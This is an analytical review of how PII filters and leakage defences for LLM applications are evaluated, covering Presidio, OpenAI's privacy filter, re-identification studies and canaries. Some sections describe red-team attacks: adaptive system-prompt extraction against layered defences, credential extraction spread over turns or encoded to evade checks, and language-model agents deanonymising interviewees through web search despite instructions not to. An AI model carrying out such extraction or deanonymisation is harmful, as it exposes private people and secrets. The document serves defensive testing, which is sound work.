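Furukawa and Oprea inserted invented personal details into medical and legal conversations and then masked them with Presidio. They were studying whether a model trained on such conversations leaks the details, so the Presidio figures are a side result. They report results for six types of detail: names, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, locations and dates. Of the three tests, this one has the fairest choice of types, because Presidio looks for all six and the test includes no competing filter. They don't list the recognisers or state the threshold.

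The data is easy in one respect, because a program generated the email addresses and every phone number follows one American pattern. A pattern rule should therefore get a perfect score on email, and the perfect score here is little evidence that a filter would catch an address that a customer types with a space in it. Presidio hid 99% of the phone numbers but gave about a fifth of them the wrong label, so its recall was only 0.78 when the label had to be correct.

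Locations have no fixed format. Presidio missed nearly half of them when only the correct label counted, and 38% when any label counted. It labeled some street addresses and postcodes as names.

The precision of 0.13 on dates is partly due to a difference in definition. Presidio's recogniser marks any date or time, but the invented user profiles contain only a date of birth, so a mention of an appointment next Tuesday probably counted as a false alarm. Presidio also marked medication quantities as dates, which is an error under any definition.

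Such errors affect what people can do with the masked text. Models trained on it left placeholders in 36% of the medical replies that called for personal details and 15% of the legal ones, while models trained on the original text left none. The accuracy figures for medical and legal text are identical to two decimals in all but one case, so they may not be independent measurements.

IBM's comparison for OneShield, its own guardrail platform, shows how far one type can move between datasets. Asthana, Mahindru and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models*, tested IBM's detector against Presidio and Amazon Comprehend on about 1,500 items that IBM had labelled itself, and on a public dataset. These are F1 scores:

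| Type and dataset | OneShield | Presidio | Comprehend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport numbers, IBM's data | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Passport numbers, public data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Phone numbers, IBM's data | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Phone numbers, public data | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Credit cards, IBM's data | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Locations, IBM's data | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The paper's abstract gives only the passport result on IBM's data. On the public data, Presidio did as well as IBM's detector, and it did better on credit cards, where a checksum helps. Asthana and colleagues don't report Presidio's settings, which could explain why it scored 0.10 on phone numbers when Furukawa and Oprea's figures work out to an F1 of 0.87. Presidio gives phone numbers a lower score when no word such as "phone" is nearby, so a high score threshold could produce such a gap.

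### OpenAI's privacy filter

OpenAI's filter is a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, of which it uses about 50 million for any one token. It looks for eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It labels each token either as ordinary text or as the beginning, middle, end or whole of an identifier in one of these categories, which makes 33 possible labels. A final step picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so that an identifier can't end before it has begun.

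OpenAI (2026) reports an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in several languages, with 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall. OpenAI used only the benchmark's test portion and didn't train on the rest. But it left out categories that the filter doesn't have, whereas the 25-language test included categories that Presidio doesn't have. OpenAI then reviewed the filter's apparent errors, found that many were mistakes in the benchmark's labels, and corrected some of them by rule, which raised F1 to 97.4%. A review that starts from a model's errors tends to favour that model, because it misses wrong labels that match the model's output. The effect is small here, and nearly all of it is on precision.

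Outside figures are much lower. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports that the filter had an F1 of 0.587, a precision of 0.619 and a recall of 0.627 on 100 synthetic documents, such as payslips, invoices and bank statements. Sadani and Kumar say these documents come with the model. (The usual formula would give an F1 of 0.623, so they may have averaged the F1 scores of individual documents.) Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses caused the most misses.

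Sadani and Kumar also masked 100 new documents from the same generator and searched the output for the true values. On average, 24.9% of these values remained in full. That is lower than the 37% of identifiers the filter missed in the first test, perhaps because a partly masked value no longer counts as present.

The maker's figure and the outside one can both be right, because payslips in several languages aren't much like the text in PII-Masking-300k. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets, found a similar spread. The filter scored 0.855 on data from AI4Privacy, which also published PII-Masking-300k, but 0.596 on customer support messages and 0.559 on another synthetic collection. GPT-4o did better than the filter on medical, legal and financial text. OpenAI reports that further training on a small amount of data raised the filter's F1 on one specialised task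 from 54% to 96%. Without such training, a company would probably see results nearer the lower figures.

Exact scoring makes the filter look worse than it is. In the 25-language test, its F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when spans had to match exactly, a far larger drop than for any other detector. Sadani and Kumar noticed that its spans sometimes include the space before an identifier, which would fail an exact match but exposes no personal data. The filter's recall of 0.57 on highly sensitive details makes it look better than it is, because much of that recall came from broad labels for account and identity numbers. The filter has no category for religion or health.

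### Masking only what a question doesn't need

A filter that hides every identifier can make the model useless. If a customer asks whether a shop delivers to her village, the model needs the village's name to answer, but not her card number. Shen and colleagues built PII-Bench to test whether a system can distinguish the personal details a question requires from those it doesn't. It has 2,842 synthetic samples, each with a description of one or more people, a question, and a list of the details needed to answer it.

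One study compared GPT-4o's answers on 200 descriptions under three ways of masking personal details. It measured privacy as the share of personal details hidden, and usefulness as how close each answer was to the one GPT-4o gave with nothing masked.

| Masking | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Only what the question doesn't need | 0.83 | 0.89 |

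The last row probably shows perfect masking rather than what a filter achieves today. A sample contains 13.3 personal details on average, of which 2.28 are needed to answer its question. Hiding the rest would mask 83% of the details, which matches the figure in the table.

Models are much worse at choosing for themselves which details a question needs. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.63 on this with a plain prompt and 0.72 when it combined several attempts, while people scored 0.95. The model that does the choosing also has to read everything, so a company that masks data to keep it from an outside provider would need to run that model itself. The two small models in the test scored only 0.33 and 0.41 with the plain prompt.

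### From one identifier to a whole document

These recall figures are all per identifier, but one missed name can be enough to expose a person. If a filter finds each identifier with probability r and misses are independent, it finds all n identifiers in a text with probability rⁿ. At 95% recall, the chance of finding all ten identifiers in a text is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Recall per identifier | 3 identifiers | 10 identifiers | 24 identifiers |
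|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |

A short message to a chatbot may contain three identifiers, while the records in the 25-language test contain 24 marked identifiers on average. To find every identifier in 99% of texts that contain ten, a filter needs 99.9% recall, above the 98% that OpenAI reports on the benchmark it chose. At its recall on the tutoring data, Presidio would find all ten in only about one such text in 20.

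In practice, a filter's misses aren't independent, so the same recall can leave very different numbers of texts clean. Suppose 100 texts contain ten identifiers each and a filter misses 50 of the 1,000, for a recall of 95%. If every miss falls in a different text, only 50 texts come out clean. If the filter misses every identifier in five texts, perhaps because their writers never use capital letters, the other 95 are clean. A tester can show how many texts are clean by reporting the share with no identifier left, which takes no more labelling than recall does.

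## Why data leakage is harder to test than detection

A text can still reveal who it is about after a filter has removed every identifier. Leakage is what a reader can learn about a person or a secret from an application's output. The detection tests in the last section measured only the share of recognisable identifiers that a filter finds. Three cases from the online shop show how that share can fail to reflect leakage.

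An attacker might get the chatbot to reveal another customer's phone number a few digits at a time, so that no single reply contains anything shaped like a phone number. A reply might also identify a customer without naming her, by including the earlier remark about the only dentist in the village. Conversely, a filter that looks for names will flag a reply that names the author of a cookbook the shop sells, and a test may well count that as a success even though the reply reveals nothing private.

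For a simple secret, a tester can put a number on leakage. If the reader starts with a set of equally likely possibilities, then:

leakage in bits = log₂(possibilities before reading ÷ possibilities after reading)

A ten-digit number has ten billion possible values. Revealing its last four digits leaves a million, a leak of about 13 bits out of 33. The remark about the dentist narrows a village of 2,000 people to one person, a leak of about 11 bits. But these figures depend on what the reader already knew, which testers rarely know. Someone who has the first six digits from an old receipt needs only the other four.

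### Real data and its substitutes

A good test would use texts in which real people disclose real details, but hardly anyone can share such texts. *SurrogateShield* reports that no public collection of real queries to language models has labels for the personal data in them, because building one would mean publishing the data that filters are supposed to protect. Vats and colleagues had the same problem when they wanted to check their generated records against real ones. The public court cases they considered are all in English and cover only four broad categories of identifier, and getting a data-use agreement for the hospital records would have taken too long. So they can't say whether detectors would rank the same way on real text as on generated records.

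Generated text tends to be too regular. A language model wrote *SurrogateShield*'s test queries to a specification, and some of them list a labelled name, email address, date of birth and card number in a row. Presidio found 93% of the identifiers in these queries, counting only types that it and the rival system both detect. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) used more than 10,000 customer-service conversations between people, with invented customer details, and Presidio found 56% of the identifiers in them. These conversations also include different types of identifier, such as usernames and order numbers, so regularity probably explains only part of the gap.

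Albanese and colleagues call this recall "privacy". Google's data loss prevention service scored 0.65, and two language models run locally and told to replace names, numbers and similar details with realistic false ones scored 0.99. The score covers eight kinds of detail listed in the dataset, such as email addresses and account numbers. A recall of 0.99 is a good result, but it doesn't make the text anonymous, because a conversation without any of these details can still describe the customer's circumstances closely enough for a neighbour to recognise her. Nobody in the study tried to identify anyone.

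### Disagreement about what is sensitive

A tester who wants to count serious leaks separately from trivial ones needs people to agree on which is which. Two annotators checked 510 identifiers for Vats and colleagues, including whether each had the right sensitivity rating. They agreed on 90.5% of the ratings, which sounds high, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.25. Kappa corrects for chance agreement as follows:

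κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For both published figures to hold, chance agreement must have been about 87%. It can be that high when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each annotator accepts 932 of 1,000 ratings and rejects 68. If they picked their rejections at random, they would still agree on about 873 ratings, almost all of which both had accepted. To agree on 90.5%, they need to share only about 20 of their 68 rejections. So when one annotator rejected a rating, the other would agree less than a third of the time.

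The low kappa means that the 90.5% comes mostly from easy items. It doesn't show that the annotators were careless, because kappa is often low when objections are rare. Three language models that scored the quality of the records also gave their lowest marks to the sensitivity ratings.

People might object to how the rules rank identifiers. Vats and colleagues put ethnicity in the most sensitive group and nationality in the least sensitive. A date of birth is in the top group because it helps to link records, while a home address is in the middle group. A shop might want different rules. A customer's order for a pregnancy test could matter more to her than her address, and it matters far more if her employer sees it than if the warehouse does. A fixed rating for each type of identifier can't account for these differences.

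### Shortened and disguised mentions

Vats and colleagues also recorded whether each identifier appeared in full, shortened (to initials or the last four digits of a number) or disguised. Presidio's recall was 0.23 on full mentions, 0.02 on shortened ones and 0.07 on disguised ones. Pattern rules fail here because they look for the full form of an identifier, and the last four digits of a card number lack its length and checksum. The language models did much better on shortened mentions, with a recall of 0.78 for GPT-4.1 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their recall also fell on disguised ones.

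Some of these misses aren't leaks. The disguised group includes names garbled by a scanner, which people can often still read, and placeholders such as "REDACTED", which tell the reader almost nothing. A filter that ignores a placeholder loses recall without exposing anybody. The benchmark also labels some hypothetical mentions that disclose nothing about a real customer. The score of 0.02 on shortened mentions is more worrying, because the last four digits of an account number may be enough to pass a telephone security check.

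Any check that reads one reply at a time will miss an identifier spread over several replies. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested this with 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to extract a small part of a password or similar credential. Their monitor estimates how many bits each reply reveals and keeps a running total. They report that it caught attacks that single-reply checks missed.

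The monitor can raise an alarm but can't certify that a conversation is safe, because it gives only a lower bound on leakage. It also can't score any single reply above about 4.1 bits, little more than the information in one random digit, so an application needs another check to catch a credential leaked in a single reply. Chauhan and Revankar call their results preliminary and their set of conversations small.

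### Guessing what a mask hides

Jobs, towns and dates are quasi-identifiers, details that don't identify anyone on their own but can when combined. *SurrogateShield* cites research by Latanya Sweeney, who found that the combination of postcode, date of birth and gender is unique for 87% of people in the United States. Filters leave many such details in place, so counting masked spans can't show whether the masking worked. The tester needs an attacker who tries to work out the masked values from the remaining text (an inference test) or to connect the text to a named person through other sources (a linkage test).

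*SurrogateShield* reports an inference test on 100 queries containing 196 personal details. The attacker, a small language model called Claude Haiku, was given the kinds of detail that were missing. When Presidio had replaced the details with placeholders, the attacker recovered three (1.5%), including one of 53 names and two of 17 places. When the rival system had replaced them with realistic false values, it recovered none. A gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two methods were equally safe, so the test doesn't show that false values protect better.

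It is also weak evidence about real messages. The names in the queries were picked at random, so no model could infer them from the surrounding text. A real customer's name is connected to her job, town and complaint. False values carry no trace of the originals, so *SurrogateShield* argues that a larger model would do no better against them. But the rest of the message can still identify the person, as the paper acknowledges with the example of a user who says she is the only radiologist at a particular hospital.

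Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used real documents, 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the identifiers to mask. Their attacker searches a collection of background documents for passages related to each mask and has a language model fill in the missing words. It then uses each answer as a clue for the next mask. They gave it either general background, such as court summaries and legal reports, or a collection that included the original judgments. These are the shares of masked spans that it recovered exactly, in the version that recovered most overall:

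| Masked spans | General background | Original judgments included |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 6.6% | 81.5% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 16.2% | 55.2% |
| All | 15.3% | 57.2% |

The masking is the same in both columns, so a recovery rate means little unless the tester says what the attacker knew. Even the "general" background gave the attacker a fair amount of help, because it included articles that a language model had written from the original cases. But the attacker was weak. Even with the originals in its collection, it failed on more than 40% of the spans, which a person comparing the two documents could fill in easily. A low recovery rate can therefore mean either good masking or a weak attacker.

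### Naming the person

Scoring a linkage test requires knowing the true identity of the person behind each text, and real anonymised text usually comes without that information. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) first tried to identify people from 1,250 anonymised interviews that Anthropic had published about how people use AI at work. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking, but nobody could confirm the matches, and the researchers couldn't tell how many people a better attacker would have found.

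They therefore had a language model write 822 interviews based on public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. Reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The attackers were language models in 15 configurations, some without web search for comparison. The best five configurations identified the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Without search, three models identified the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews, using what they had learned in training.

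Wen and Li then masked 143 of the interviews with Presidio. The average success rate of twelve configurations fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one of them still identified the right person in 85.3% of the interviews. Presidio changed just 0.42% of the characters, partly because reviewers had already removed the names. The remaining text was ordinary wording, such as a description of somebody's role, a project and the years they spent on it. Together, these details may fit only one person, even though none of them is a name or a number with a fixed format.

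The 85.3% doesn't apply to anonymised text in general, because all 143 interviews were ones in which at least one configuration had already succeeded, and everyone in the study had a public web page. A customer who has never posted anything about herself would be much harder to find. The unmasked figures probably come from the same runs that selected the sample. If so, part of the fall from 75.1% may be ordinary variation between runs.

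The 85.3% reported for the twelve configurations together could also be too low. The best single model, Kimi K3, has exactly the same score, which would mean that the other eleven configurations identified nobody Kimi K3 had missed. In another condition, where Wen and Li replaced details with false ones, Kimi K3 succeeded on 57% of the interviews and the twelve together on 69%. The published 85.3% may therefore be Kimi K3's score alone, with the combined figure higher.

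Even with these reservations, this result is far more serious than *SurrogateShield*'s 1.5%, although both tests used Presidio. The attacker in *SurrogateShield* had to recover invented values with no outside help, while the attackers here had to name real people and could search the web. A company that publishes customer conversations, or gives them to a contractor, should worry about the second kind of attacker.

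Wen and Li also told the models not to identify anyone. Average success fell to 21.6%, but 58% of the 989 answers that withheld the name still described the person in detail. One answer gave a research post and two named institutions. In 37% of the 989, the model had found the name during its search. A test that looked only for the name in the final answer would count all 989 as safe.

Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose it, the model named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Testers should therefore report wrong names separately from refusals, because a defence that leads the attacker to a stranger exposes that person to the harm instead. Other researchers can't yet repeat the test freely because Wen and Li haven't released the interviews, which were written by a model but point to real people.

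### Checking for a listed secret

Leakage is much easier to test for when the tester knows exactly what must not get out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token and a database access code, into a chatbot's instructions and tested nine configurations, one of them with no defence. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

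The attacker was an adaptive language model that sent ten attacks per round and built on those that came closest to succeeding. It ran for up to 500 rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts across the study. Each reply got a score from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each longer phrase copied from its instructions.

| Defence | First round with a score of at least 0.9 |
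|---|---|
| Filtering the user's input | 39 |
| Telling the model to keep secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Giving the instructions higher priority | 247 |
| Repeating the security rules after the user's text | 277 |
| Checking the output in application code | never |
| All of these together | never |
| All of these except the output check | never |

The output check is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 further attempts against it, alone or with the other defences, although the six runs of 5,000 attempts they describe would total 30,000. Without the check, 23 of 5,000 attacks scored above zero against the other defences combined, but none scored above 0.10, which is too low for a reply to include a secret. The researchers present the output check as the only defence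 that held, which is true only if copied phrases count as leaks. The other defences combined also protected the secrets, at least for 5,000 attempts.

Such a check is easier to build than a personal-data filter because the application already has the list. It doesn't need to detect unfamiliar names or classify a town as sensitive or not, and a long random token almost never appears in a harmless reply. The list also makes the check easier to test, because the tester knows every correct answer in advance and can score thousands of replies in seconds without annotators.

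A shop could treat some personal data the same way by comparing each reply with its own records and blocking any phone number or email address that belongs to a customer other than the one asking. This would work less well for names, because many customers share them.

But the zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check and the score use nearly the same rule. The check blocks replies that contain text from the instructions, and the score counts only such replies as leaks. If the chatbot reworded a secret, encoded it or spelled it out in pieces, both would miss it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they didn't test attacks spread over several messages. They also found that an attacker could learn something from changes in when the model refused, even if the secret never appeared. They report no false-alarm rate, although the check could also block ordinary replies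 that share a phrase with the instructions.

Chauhan and Revankar's results suggest that rewording and encoding could matter a lot. In their tests, simple text matching had an F1 score of only 0.51 at detecting attempts to extract credentials. They attribute this kind of weakness to encodings that change how the secret looks. Matching against a list of known secrets would also miss a secret that was not on the list. If the application checked only the model's replies, it would also miss a secret that the model passed to a tool.

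### What zero leaks can prove

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of causing a leak and the attempts are independent. The chance of no leaks in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest leak rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 15,000 attempts, p is about 0.02%, so even an ideal test could not rule out about 200 leaks per million attacks.

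The 0.02% upper bound holds only if the attempts are independent draws from the attacks that matter in practice. An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because each round builds on the one before, and an attacker that starts with a poor idea may spend thousands of attempts on variations of it. The study has only a few separate runs. If each run counts as one trial, no successes in six runs gives an upper bound of about 39% on the share of similar 500-round campaigns that would succeed, and no successes in three gives 63%. These bounds are too high if the attacker explored widely within each run, but 0.02% is too low.

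A single successful attack also makes earlier failures a poor guide to future leaks, because an attacker can reuse it. The defence that repeated its security rules lasted 276 rounds, or 2,760 attacks, without a score of 0.9. At that point, the formula would have put the rate of such serious leaks below about 0.11%, but then an attack worked. Most importantly, the bound covers only leaks that the score can recognise, so repeating the test would not reveal leaks of reworded secrets.

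### Planted markers

A tester who doesn't know what personal data an application holds can still test for leaks by planting a canary, a unique piece of made-up data, in the records the application should protect and then looking for it in the output. For the shop, the canary might be an invented customer with a phone number that occurs nowhere else. If that number appears in someone else's conversation, the application has leaked it, and the tester has found the leak without exposing a real person.

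*ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples from their prompts, describes three kinds of canary: random strings of characters, combinations of rare words, and false facts, such as claims that contradict common knowledge. A random string is easy to search for, but it looks nothing like the personal details in real records, and a model may be more or less likely to repeat it than a name. A false fact is more like ordinary text, and a person could recognise it after the model reworded it, though a simple search might miss it.

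Some guardrail products use a similar idea while an application is running, adding a marker to the chatbot's instructions and raising an alarm if it appears in a reply. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested two open-source tools that do this, Vigil and Rebuff. Their test set had 11,000 attacks meant to make a chatbot reveal its instructions, built from attacks they had confirmed worked. They concluded that the marker checks in both tools, as implemented, were not effective at detecting such leaks. One likely weakness of any such check is that a reply can repeat the instructions without the marker.

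Canaries can also act as decoys among real credentials. If an application holds m real credentials and k planted ones that look just like them, and an attacker takes one at random, then according to Chauhan and Revankar:

chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β)

β is the chance that the alarm misses a canary that has leaked. With one real credential and three planted ones, a perfect alarm would catch the theft 75% of the time. If it missed half of the leaked canaries because the model had altered them, the figure would fall to 37.5%. And if something in the application showed which credential worked, the attacker would take that one and the canaries would detect nothing.

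A canary that stays hidden shows only that this record didn't leak in this test. A canary also can't show whether somebody could trace masked text to a real person. The shop's invented customer has no web page, employer or neighbours, so an attacker who searched for her would find nothing, however much her messages described. Testing whether masked text can be traced requires a real person's details, which brings back the problems of consent and sharing that led testers to use invented customers.
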